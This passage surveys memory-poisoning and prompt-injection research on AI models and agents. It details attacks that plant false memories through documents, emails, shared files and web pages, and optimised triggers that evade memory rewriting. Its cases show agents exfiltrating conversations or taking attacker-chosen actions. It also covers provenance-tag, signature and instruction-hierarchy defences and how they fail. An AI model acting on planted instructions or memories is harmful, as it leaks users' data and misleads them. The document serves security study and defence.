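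The attacker controls a document, web page or code repository that the user shows to the assistant, but can't see the assistant's memory or later conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues prepare the attack in two steps. They first search for a reusable template that an attacker can fill with any false memory. One language model proposes templates, another explains why the failed ones didn't work, and the cycle repeats. The researchers then choose the template that works best on assistants not used in the search.

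They then reword the false memory so that later searches will find it. The attacker lists questions q₁ to qₙ that the user might ask, and looks for the version m′ with the highest average similarity to them:

(1/n) Σᵢ sim(e(m′), e(qᵢ)).

Here e turns a text into its vector, and sim is the cosine similarity that semantic caches use. A language model rejects any version that changes the meaning.

The tests paired documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false memories. Of these memories, 500 were meant to change how the assistant talks or what information it has about the user, and 200 were meant to make it take an action. The table shows how often the assistants saved the false memories. The last column gives the share of retrieved memories that led to the attacker's intended action when the user's request was on a related topic.

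| Model | Behaviour memory saved by the model | Action memory saved by the model | Action memory saved by a separate manager | Action taken after retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
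| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |

The 99.8% for GPT-5.5 is the rate at which the model saved behaviour memories through its own memory tool. The 60% to 89% in the last column covers only cases where a memory was successfully written and retrieved. For requests on unrelated topics, the assistants acted on 6% to 17% of the retrieved memories.

How often a model saves false memories depends partly on its instructions and memory tools. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with the instructions and tools typical of Claude or Gemini. Claude remained fairly resistant to action memories even in more permissive setups, which suggests that its training also helps. In a small manual check on the public websites of three assistants, the attacks succeeded in most cases, but the check used only attacks that had already worked in the main tests.

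Instructions in the system prompt can block many of these writes. Pulipaka and colleagues automatically refined a set of instructions against forming memories from outside content. With these instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved only 6.2% of the behaviour memories. But when the researchers repeated their search for a template against the defended prompt, the rate rose to 64.6%. GPT-5.4 saved 2.6% under the same adaptive attack, so the protection varied widely between models.

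Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved an action memory, but it acted on 60% of those that reached it. A model may therefore act on a false memory that it would not have saved itself, for example when a developer switches models without cleaning the memory.

### Text that survives selection and rewriting

Many memory systems select only some facts and rewrite them before saving them. MemPoison, from May 2026, is an attack designed for this process. Wang and colleagues compared it with the earlier attacks on three such systems. The table shows the range of success rates across the personal, medical and financial agents.

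| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

AgentPoison often failed because the memory system removed its trigger as meaningless, reworded it, or saved the trigger and the malicious content as two separate facts. MINJA's long chains of reasoning lost steps or ended up in separate entries.

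MemPoison also uses a trigger, but a language model first composes a sentence in which the trigger and the malicious content depend on each other, so the memory system is likely to treat the sentence as one fact. Without this step, the attack never succeeded on Mem0, although about half of the attempts still got both parts into memory.

The trigger itself imitates a name. Memory systems change the wording of a sentence freely but usually copy names of people, places and organisations exactly. Wang and colleagues use a model that recognises names in text to propose replacements for each word fragment of the trigger, and choose among them with two measures. The first is small when sentences that contain the trigger have similar vectors:

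L(conc) = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖E(xᵢ) − μ‖².

Here x₁ to x_B are sample sentences with the trigger, E gives their vectors, and μ is the average of those vectors. The second measure is small when these sentences are far from ordinary text:

L(iso) = (1/BN) Σᵢ Σₙ max(0, δ − ‖E(xᵢ) − cₙ‖).

The points c₁ to c_N are the centres of N groups of ordinary texts, and δ is the distance the attacker wants to keep from them. If δ is 1, a sentence at a distance of 0.7 from a centre adds 0.3 to the sum, and one at a distance of 1.2 adds nothing. A low value of the first measure helps the agent retrieve the planted entry when a question contains the trigger. A low value of the second keeps the entry out of the results for other questions, so the agent seems to work normally. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of an agent without a planted entry.

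The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the memory system uses, because a trigger optimised on one model often worked on others, though less well on some. One planted entry was enough. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time after 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the memory merged, updated or forgot entries. Rewriting both the entries and the questions with another language model almost eliminated AgentPoison, but MemPoison still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

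All these rates assume that the question contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could choose a phrase the victim is likely to use, or hide the trigger in a web page that the victim asks the agent to summarise. They did not measure how often either would happen. In the three-stage formula, the retrieval rate is high because the experiment puts the trigger in the question. The sleeper attack does not need a trigger, but it depends on the user raising a suitable topic.

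Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent through its normal chat interface by presenting a malicious medical recommendation as the user's preference. The success rate was at least 96% with four of the seven models, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which saved only a fifth of the planted preferences. In an earlier experiment, where a separate memory system wrote the entries and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered the questions, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases. The two setups differ in other ways too, but the contrast resembles the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the sleeper study. Both models screened what they saved much more strictly than what they read from memory.

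Even a careful check at the time of writing can miss an attack, because it examines one entry at a time and an attacker can divide the harmful content among several. *MemIncept*, a 2026 attack, plants records that each resemble a normal question and steer the agent to the wrong result only in combination. Its developers report success rates close to those of openly malicious entries, and say that automated filters and human reviewers found the records difficult to flag. Gao and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *MemPoison*, similarly conclude that checks at the time of writing admit records that look harmless and become harmful only when the agent later retrieves them together or when a trigger activates them.

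## How well memory poisoning works in realistic conditions

MINJA, the attack that needs only ordinary questions, has produced very different results in different tests. Its developers got malicious records into memory in over 95% of attempts and achieved the attack's final goal in over 70% on most datasets. Wang and colleagues had much less success with it on agents that already held 2,000 legitimate memories. One likely reason is that legitimate entries take up places in the prompt that malicious ones could otherwise fill.

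### Attacks on a memory already in use

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. All staff share the agent's memory. For each new question, the agent retrieves similar earlier questions and their solutions as examples. The attacker, an ordinary user, wants the agent to look up the wrong patient when someone asks about a particular person.

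In the baseline test, the memory was empty before the attack, so the agent could find only the attacker's examples. The researchers then repeated the attack on a memory with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient. The table shows how often the agent returned the wrong patient's data.

| Model | Empty memory, agent retrieves 3 entries | Six honest entries, retrieves 3 | Six honest entries, retrieves 5 | Six honest entries, retrieves 10 |
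|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6% | 20% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0% | 13% | 27% |

The tests with honest entries used four malicious questions instead of two, which made no significant difference.

The agent's search compares questions by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into another. A malicious entry contains a second patient's number and some extra text, so honest entries about the same patient usually rank higher. When the agent retrieved three entries, malicious ones reached the prompt in only about a quarter of cases with GPT-4o-mini. Llama still accepted nearly all the malicious entries but never used the wrong number. Sunil and colleagues think it followed the pattern of the correct examples.

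With six honest and four malicious entries in memory, an agent that retrieves ten entries reads all of them. GPT-4o-mini still made the error less often than it did with an empty memory, which suggests that honest examples help even when malicious ones are in the same prompt.

Sunil and colleagues infer that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison, but this doesn't quite follow. The malicious entry competes only with entries that resemble the victim's question, and even a very large memory may have none about a newly arrived patient. The experiment also tested only one pair of patients and one question, on two fairly weak models.

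### Trust scores that block too much or too little

The same study tested a defence that gives each candidate memory entry a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depends on whether the agent's code looks safe and relevant, whether its answer is correct, and whether the entry contains phrases typical of the attack. Only entries with a high enough score are stored. An entry's score then falls with age, and the agent stops retrieving the entry once its score drops below a threshold. To check correctness, the defence compares answers with a test dataset's labels, which a hospital agent in real use wouldn't have.

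Sunil and colleagues tested this defence against 101 malicious questions. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and judge, it rejected all 23 candidate entries that reached it, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of the accepted entries were malicious.

All 82 entries had a perfect score of 1.0, so the filter at retrieval wouldn't have removed any of them. Lowering scores with age wouldn't have helped either, because honest and malicious entries of the same age lose the same amount. The score reflected how convincing an entry seemed to the model and didn't account for who had written it.

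### One email instead of hundreds of copies

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, raise a different objection to the early attacks. AgentPoison and MINJA require access to the memory or to the agent itself. The *Zombie Agents* attack on searchable memory does not need this access, but it works only after the agent has stored the same malicious text hundreds of times, and a memory system that removes duplicates would defeat it.

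Their own attack, GhostWriter, needs a single email or calendar invitation, such as one falsely announcing a colleague's new email address. As in the sleeper attack, the attacker rewords the message to make later retrieval more likely. In GhostWriter, the rewording brings the message's vector close to those of typical emails on the same subject from a public collection. In the tests, the attacker and the agents used different embedding models.

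Torres and colleagues built office assistants around five published memory systems, ran them with four models, and filled each memory with a simulated working week. Over 16 attack scenarios, the assistants stored an average of 98% of the malicious messages and acted on about 60%. The lowest action rate was 28%, for ExpeL running on Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL stores records of past tasks, which the model treats as examples rather than facts.

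The 98% is high mostly because many of these memory systems save something from every message. OpenClaw, which relies more on the model's judgement about what to save, saved a smaller share of malicious content in the tests by Dash and colleagues. The later request in each GhostWriter test was also the kind the attacker had prepared the message for. The 60% therefore applies to a well-targeted attack on an unprotected assistant with a small memory.

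When asked to look for prompt injection, a GPT model flagged 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request.

Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model rate each candidate memory before the agent saves it. The middle of its three settings uses four ratings between 0 and 1: the origin o, the reliability r, the type t and the usefulness u. It combines them into a usefulness score U and a vulnerability score V,

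U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o),

and saves the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

An instruction has t = 1 and an untrusted email has o = 0.2, so an instruction in such an email scores V = 0.8 and the agent doesn't save it. Contact details have t = 0.1, so a false address in the same email scores only V = 0.08. If the judge considers the address essential but unreliable, U is 0.6 and the agent saves it. The formula can't stop a false change of address, whatever its source, if the judge classes it as contact information and considers it useful. In the tests, this setting still admitted at least 70% of the malicious messages with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

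The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and immediately rejects anything that could easily change the agent's behaviour. A second model then looks for signs that the message has manipulated the first. This setting admitted an average of 15% of malicious messages with three of the models, but 77% with Llama. Screening memories again at retrieval reduced the attack's overall success rate to 20% with Llama and below 12% with the other models. The assistants still did their ordinary work almost as well as before.

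Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and tested only attackers who did not know about the defence. Adapting an attack to a defence can make a large difference, as it did for Pulipaka and colleagues' sleeper attack on a defended prompt.

### Harm divided among several entries

The MemPoison benchmark by Gao and colleagues (not the attack of the same name) contains 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. A direct case plants one false statement, for example that a company's software service has moved to a new address. A distributed case splits the falsehood across several individually plausible statements, for example that a second server exists, that it is faster, and that it has a certain address. A dormant case plants something that takes effect only in a certain situation, such as when the user prepares a month-end report.

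The researchers tested agents on ten models and three types of memory. Without malicious entries, the agents gave the right response in 94% of cases. When malicious entries were present, the share of cases in which the agent responded as the attacker wanted (the corruption rate) ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for the newer GPT-5.

These rates apply to carefully made attacks, because human reviewers had discarded implausible cases and repaired or removed distributed ones whose parts failed to work together. Dormant cases had the highest corruption rate and made up half the benchmark, so their large share raised the average.

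Corruption was consistently higher when the malicious text came from a tool result or another agent than when it came from the user. This matters for agents that read email or web pages, because outsiders can write to those channels without an account. Memory systems that stored text as intact passages were more vulnerable than those that split it into separate facts.

| Defence | All cases | Direct | Distributed | Dormant |
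|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Ranking search results by source reliability | 52% | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Memory sanitisation | 27% | 8% | 30% | 37% |
| Consistency check before saving | 20% | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model as judge before saving | 18% | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Combination of several defences | 11% | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Memory sanitisation, the trust-score defence of Sunil and colleagues, did better here than in their own tests and left ordinary accuracy at 93%. But it was much weaker against distributed and dormant attacks than against direct ones.

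Ranking by source reliability barely affected direct attacks but greatly reduced distributed ones. An analysis that Gao and colleagues carried out suggests why. They remove a retrieved entry i, run the request again and measure how much the response changes:

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ).

Here r is the original response, r₋ᵢ the response without the entry, and d the difference between them. For two entries, they also calculate

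Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ),

where r₋ᵢⱼ is the response without either entry. Suppose an attack needs both entries, and removing either one changes the response by 0.5. Removing both also changes it by 0.5, because the attack fails once one is missing, so Ω = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. If each entry did its own separate harm of 0.5, removing both would change the response by 1, and Ω would be 0.

The average for distributed attacks was 0.176, which is consistent with their parts depending on each other. If they do, a defence only has to keep one part out of the prompt, and ranking less reliable sources lower in the search results often does this.

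The figures for the consistency check may overstate how well it works. The runs that measured ordinary accuracy loaded only the background facts of each case, without the later update, so they don't seem to test whether the check would also reject a genuine change of address, which contradicts the memory just as a false one does.

### What happens over dozens of sessions

In most of these experiments, researchers plant an entry and then test whether it works. In MemoryDojo, the benchmark of 155 task sequences, Yang and colleagues let the agent keep working and updating its memory. In the main tests, the attacker's only step is to add malicious text to one tool result in the first session. The researchers then count how many later tasks include the action the attacker wanted.

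The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first two columns of figures, all tasks in a sequence belong to one field, such as banking or travel. In the last two, the tasks come from four fields, and the memory already contains about 48 ordinary conversations. "Tuned" text is text that another language model has repeatedly rewritten to work better on the given memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, untuned text | Later tasks affected, tuned text | Later tasks affected, memory with history | Sequences affected at least once, memory with history |
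|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 5% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 2% | 13% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 3% | 22% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 5% | 45% |

An existing history weakened the attack in every system, as Sunil and colleagues found with their six entries. The mixture of fields explains some of the difference between the columns, but success rates also fell when Yang and colleagues added the history to sequences that were already mixed. In A-MEM and Memora, the history weakened the attack mainly by making the agents retrieve malicious content much less often. When they did retrieve it, they acted on it about as often as before.

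The last column matters most for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. With Memora, the malicious text affected only 5% of later tasks but influenced at least one task in 45% of sequences. A test with one request after each attack would not show how the risk builds up over many tasks.

Letta changed the most. It keeps a core memory that is present in every session, and without the history its rate of affected tasks stayed at around 15% after more than 30 sessions. With the history, the malicious text affected no later tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta put into its core memory. Memory systems could therefore rank very differently on security for a new user than for someone who has had the assistant for months.

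MemoryDojo also shows that agents can make further copies of malicious content in memory. When A-MEM retrieved malicious content in the tuned single-field tests, the results included a later copy in 63% of cases, usually together with the original. Gao and colleagues found that removing the planted entries restored the right response in about nine out of ten corrupted cases, but their agents had not made copies over further sessions. Deleting only the original entry from a long-used memory may therefore leave the attack in place.

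### Demonstrations on commercial assistants

Researchers have also planted memories in products that people use. In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. His Embrace The Red blog post, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, describes how a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to send all later conversations to the attacker. The app sent the data in the address of an invisible image that it loaded from the attacker's server.

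Rehberger reported in May 2024 that false memories could be planted, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. After he demonstrated that data could be stolen, OpenAI blocked the image route in September. Web pages could still write to memory after the fix.

His demonstration on Google's Gemini followed in February 2025. Gemini normally didn't use its memory tool while processing untrusted documents. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains that a document could get around this by making Gemini include a condition in its summary, so that Gemini would save false facts when the user later said "yes". The user did say "yes", but without knowing what it would authorise. Google rated the likelihood and impact as low, although Gemini's product team might still fix the problem. Gemini displayed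 a notice when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have noticed the change.

In October 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, attacked the session summaries of an agent built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. A malicious web page influenced the summary at the end of a session, and the pipeline put that summary into the prompts of later sessions. The agent then secretly sent out the user's conversation history. Unit 42 stressed that this was an instance of the general problem of prompt injection, not a vulnerability in Amazon's platform. According to the website Automation Switch, the test ran with Bedrock's optional guardrails turned off, so it provides little evidence of how well they would have worked.

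A later attack on ChatGPT, *ZombieAgent*, shows the limits of blocking one way to get data out. The security company Radware used a shared file to write instructions into ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before it answered each question. Radware found ways to get data out despite the protections OpenAI had added.

These cases show that the attacks worked on real products at the time. They don't include success rates, and in each one a researcher had refined the attack until it worked.

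### Hidden advertising in real use

The best evidence of memory poisoning outside research comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button is a link that opens an AI assistant with a prepared prompt. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and found free tools for making such links.

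According to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), the researchers came across the practice while studying other kinds of prompt injection, so their count is a minimum, not an estimate of how common it is. They counted prompts in links that try to change an assistant's memory, which doesn't measure how many assistants saved the instruction or later recommended the company. Swipe Insight's *Microsoft blocks AI recommendation poisoning attacks targeting Copilot assistant* (2026) reports that Microsoft has responded with prompt filters and memory controls in Copilot.

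The findings show that real companies try to plant memories, but they are not evidence that criminals commonly steal data this way. Biased recommendations about medicines or investments could still do harm, and users have little reason to suspect them. The method also complicates provenance tagging, because the link puts the company's words into the user's own message, and a pipeline that records only the sender would attribute the instruction to the user.

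## Marking the source of text inside the prompt

A pipeline usually has more information about a text's source than the model does, and it can add that information to the prompt by putting each segment inside a tag with the source and a trust label, such as "email, untrusted". The developer then tells the model to follow instructions only in text with certain tags, or the provider trains it to do so. The shop's agent would follow instructions from the developer and the customer, but would treat a supplier's email as information even if it contained an instruction to pay a refund.

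### From delimiters to trained roles

Developers first put outside text between delimiters, such as quotation marks, and told the model not to obey anything inside them. Spotlighting (2024) made outside text easier to recognise by marking it throughout or encoding it. The instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, instead trained models to prioritise system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool results. StruQ, a structured-query method, trained them to treat instructions and data as separate channels. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) sorts such defences into those that change the model and those that mark the prompt.

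Both families have grown since. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists segment embeddings among the newer training methods. These add a role signal to every token, not only to the opening tag. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models on a hierarchy with five levels instead of three. Pipeline designers have meanwhile looked for tags that an attacker can't forge, and four of their schemes show how well this works.

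### Secret words for commands

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) protects sensitive commands by replacing them with secret words. An encoder replaces "delete", or any phrase with that meaning, in the user's message with a nonsense word such as "toeowx". Outside text, such as an email to summarise, does not go through the encoder. The model responds to "toeowx" with a code for a real deletion. It responds to an ordinary request to delete something with a different code, which the software outside the model treats as an error. The secret word works more like a password, since the scheme uses no cryptographic signature despite its name.

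Suo, of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, tested the scheme with GPT-4 as the encoder. The recipient was either GPT-4 with suitable instructions or ChatGLM-6B with extra training. Neither recipient output the deletion code for an unsigned command. GPT-4 handled every signed command correctly, while ChatGLM-6B handled 73% to 100% correctly, depending on the type of wording. The paper does not give the number of trials, although a rate of 96.67% for one group of encoder tests would fit 29 out of 30.

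The attacks in these tests were plain requests to delete something, in various languages and phrasings. An attacker who knew about the scheme would more likely try to get the secret word out of the model, or ask for the deletion code directly. The encoder also signs everything in the user's message, including any command that a company has put there through a link like those behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons.

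### A command word copied from a log

The scheme is safe only as long as the secret word doesn't leak, as Suo acknowledges. Suppose that on Monday an employee asks an office assistant to delete a draft invoice. The encoder turns the request into "toeowx the draft invoice", and the pipeline saves the finished prompt in a debugging log. A contractor who can read the log copies the word and writes "toeowx all of September's invoices" in a document. On Tuesday the employee asks for a summary of that document. The model treats the contractor's text as a genuine command because it contains the secret word, and the software deletes the invoices.

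This is a replay attack, and the contractor doesn't need to know how the encoder works. A nonce for each request prevents the copy from working:

| | Fixed word | New nonce for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on Monday's command, as saved in the log | toeowx | 4b81d09e |
| Mark that the contractor copies into the document | toeowx | 4b81d09e |
| Mark of a genuine command on Tuesday | toeowx | c27f5a13 |
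| Does the copy match? | Yes | No |

The contractor has to finish the document before the pipeline chooses Tuesday's nonce. An eight-digit hexadecimal nonce has 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so the contractor is very unlikely to guess it. The developer has to put the current nonce in the prompt, because a model that learned one fixed word in training can't switch to a new one each time.

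A nonce can still leak while it is valid. If an agent reads several web pages during one request and the model puts the nonce into a search query or web address, an attacker's server can return a page that contains the nonce. Choosing a new nonce for every model call would prevent this, but it would also limit the savings from a prefix cache.

The nonce shows that the pipeline built this block for this request, but not that the text inside is current. The pipeline may have put last week's approval in the block.

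The nonce also leaves the contractor's order in the prompt. The order no longer has a valid mark, but the model still reads it and has to disregard it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *FATH* that random tags leave room for contradictory instructions. The model may have to choose between the developer's rule to ignore instructions outside the tags and an attacker's instruction to ignore that rule.

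Their own method has the model answer every instruction it finds, rather than ignore any, and put answers to the user under one secret tag and all other answers under another. The pipeline derives the tags from message authentication codes and changes them with every query. Ordinary code then extracts the user's answer and discards the rest. In the researchers' tests, attack success fell to nearly zero with GPT-3.5 and to zero with Llama 3 on a benchmark for tool use. The code can extract the right answer only if the model has put it under the right tag, so the method still relies on the model's judgement.

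### Signed fences around each segment

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses real digital signatures. The pipeline wraps each segment of the prompt in a fence, a pair of tags that gives the segment's type (instructions, content or data) and its rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted). A fence can also record the source and the time. The signature covers both the text C and this metadata M,

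σ = Sign(k, H(C ‖ M)),

where k is a private key. A gateway, which is ordinary software, verifies every fence before the model receives the prompt, and rejects the whole prompt if any signature fails. The model then gets the fenced text together with an instruction never to treat untrusted content as commands. Its output is a normal answer, with no further check.

Peh, who works for the software consultancy Thoughtworks, ran the tests in October 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated restaurant reviews from 1 to 5, and half the reviews contained a false end marker followed by a "system note" with an instruction to give a rating of 100. The attacks succeeded 260 times out of 300 without fences and 0 times out of 300 with fences and the added instruction. In another test, Peh inserted a forged "trusted" fence into a review, and the gateway rejected the prompt.

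The models could not check the signatures, so the drop from 260 to 0 must have come from the tags and the instruction, which the unfenced prompts lacked. Unsigned tags with the same instruction would probably have worked as well against these attacks. The signatures mattered only in the forgery test, which Peh ran once. All the injections followed a single pattern, and Peh describes the results as a proof of concept.

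The published verification procedure checks the signature but not the timestamp or a nonce. This matters because Peh suggests signing fixed text, such as a system prompt, once and reusing it. Suppose the shop used to pay refunds without a receipt and now requires one. Someone with write access to the pipeline's store of fenced text could replace the new policy with the old one, and the gateway would accept it. The gateway also verifies each fence separately, so it would not detect a missing one. The separately signed replies in the refund example had the same weakness.

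### Hashes in the tags

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader framework, with contributors from AWS, Google, Meta and other companies. The framework puts user messages and tool results in separate tags, each with a short hash of the text, its origin and other metadata. Software checks the hashes before the model reads the prompt and can reject any text whose hash is wrong. The prompt also contains general security rules, such as not to follow instructions from tools, and the application's own policies. The output is again an ordinary answer or a tool call, but a separate component in the agent's code can restrict which tools and files the agent may use.

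As with saved session files, the hashes protect the text only if the pipeline makes them with a secret key. Neelou and colleagues compare their hashes to signed requests between web services, which do use such a key, but their description doesn't specify a key or which metadata the hash covers. Unless the hash covers a nonce or something else unique to the request, an old message would still have a valid hash.

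Neelou and colleagues report no trials of their framework. They illustrate it with an invented dialogue in which an email assistant spots an injected instruction and leaves it out of its summary. They state that their in-prompt rules greatly reduce attack success, but they give no figures and list benchmarking as future work. They also acknowledge that models may interpret the rules differently and that small models may not follow them reliably.

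### Labels that a monitor assigns

The most thorough evaluation of the four comes from Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*. The scheme uses four channels, which in falling order of trust are the system prompt, the user, retrieved documents and the web. A monitor, which is ordinary code, labels each text according to the channel it arrived through, whatever the text claims about itself. The rest of the process has three steps:

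1. The model rewrites each text below the system level as plain content without embedded commands. Shkolnikov calls this passivation.
2. The pipeline puts each rewritten text in a block with its label and a nonce for the request, and tells the model to obey only the system block.
3. The model writes its answer, and the monitor separately decides whether any action may go ahead.

In one example, the system prompt tells the model to summarise information about the Sydney Opera House, including whether it offers guided tours. A document describes the building but doesn't mention tours, while a web page mentions them and also contains an injected command. The rewriting removes the command, and the model attributes the information about tours to "a web source". In 25 such cases, the model attributed the information to the web 92% of the time. Without labels it never did, because it could not tell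 where each piece of text came from.

Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, tested the scheme on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model. The share of injections that the model resisted rose from 27% to 94%, with eight still succeeding, when another model judged whether each answer carried out the injected order. A simpler check that only looked for the demanded words gave 25% and 85%, partly because it treated merely quoting the command as obeying it. Performance on 30 ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%. When Shkolnikov used another model to design attacks against the scheme, the resistance rate was 87% over 30 scenarios.

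A smaller test on development data separated the effect of the labels from that of the rewriting. The table shows how often the model followed an injected order, and each figure is based on 12 cases.

| Channels in the prompt | No defence | Warning in the system prompt | Labelled blocks only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System, documents | 67% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| System, user, documents | 67% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
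| System, user, documents, web | 92% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The labels helped, but the rewriting seems to have helped more. The labelled blocks did worst with three channels, where in some attacks the user asked the model to follow another text containing the malicious order. The comparison is rough because there were so few cases that 25% means three failures. But in every row, removing an order from the text worked at least as well as telling the model to disregard it.

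### A correct tag that the model ignores

A language model can't reliably check a signature by reading it. Ed25519, the signature method in Prompt Fencing, requires exact arithmetic on numbers of up to 77 digits, and one wrong digit ruins the result. Software therefore has to check the signature before the prompt reaches the model. How the verified tag affects the model then depends on what the model has learned about such tags.

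Most prompt injections don't involve a false tag. When a stranger's email contains an order, the pipeline can correctly label it "email, untrusted" and sign the label, and the attack succeeds if the model follows the order anyway. The overall risk has two parts:

P(followed) = P(wrong label) × P(followed | wrong label) + P(right label) × P(followed | right label).

Signatures and nonces can reduce only the attacks that succeed because text is mislabelled. In Shkolnikov's main test the monitor labelled every text correctly, so the 6% of attacks that got through succeeded despite correct labels. Mislabelling can also happen without forgery. If an agent has copied an email's false claim into its own notes, a pipeline that checks only the last author will sign the wrong label.

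Models also respond to tags that no software has verified. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites attacks in which forged role markers made a tool's output or a retrieved document seem to come from a more privileged source. The markers worked because training had taught the models to give more weight to privileged roles. A pipeline can block these attacks by removing or escaping any outside text that resembles its own markers, but it has to recognise every variant that the model might accept.

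A label can even have the opposite of its intended effect. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) examines whether developers can isolate untrusted text by presenting it as a tool call result, which should rank lowest in the instruction hierarchy. Some models gave tool text more weight than that rank warrants. The paper's tentative explanation is that tool results in training data are usually right, since calculations and search results are often more accurate than the user or the model's own knowledge.

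If that explanation is correct, "trust" covers both believing a source and following its instructions. A tool may be reliable about the price of a parcel but have no right to order a refund, so a single scale from "trusted" to "untrusted" can't express both. The explanation would also explain why marking text as data does so little against replayed tool results and false memories. The misplaced approval in ReplayBench and the false address in GhostWriter contain no instructions, so a model that uses them as data is doing what the tag permits. In Shkolnikov's tests with planted false facts, the share of answers without the false fact rose from 67% to 82% with marking, a difference that could be due to chance.

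The zero attack success rates for Signed-Prompt and Prompt Fencing come from tests on fixed sets of attacks. Prompt-level defences that stop known attacks have usually failed in tests where attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found this for a group of defences that included spotlighting.

### Training models to respect the labels

Defenders can reply that models can get better at obeying labels. The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between roles. Each task pairs a rule from a higher role, such as never revealing a PIN, with a message from a lower role that tries to override it. An attacking model writes that message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it. A short program then checks whether the response kept the rule,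 which gives a clear training signal.

The order of priority is system, developer, user, tool. Guo and colleagues define the correct response by starting with the set B₀ of all possible responses and narrowing it role by role:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Here Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i would accept. Suppose the developer forbids revealing a PIN, the user wants an answer in French, and a web page contains an order to reveal the PIN. The developer's and user's requirements are compatible, so the set shrinks to French answers without the PIN. None of those answers would follow the web page's order, so the model should ignore it.

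Training raised the average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. These attackers broke the original model in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model in 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task on the trained model. When the trained model also checked its own responses, the attackers' success rate fell to 7.1%. Users' preference for the model's ordinary answers dropped slightly.

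This is real progress, and it makes a correct label more useful. But the human attackers used the same kinds of task as the training, and a shop whose agent processes thousands of emails could not accept a 7% failure rate against a determined attacker. The training also applies to the provider's own roles, so a developer who invents new tags, as in Prompt Fencing or A2AS, can't assume that the model will follow them equally well.

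The priority rule only settles conflicts, and an injected order may not conflict with anything. If the user asks for a good headset and a web page contains an order to recommend a certain brand, the rule as written would let the page limit which headsets the model recommends. OpenAI classes tool messages as untrusted, so it presumably doesn't intend this. Prompt Fencing has a stricter rule, under which the model must never follow orders in untrusted text.

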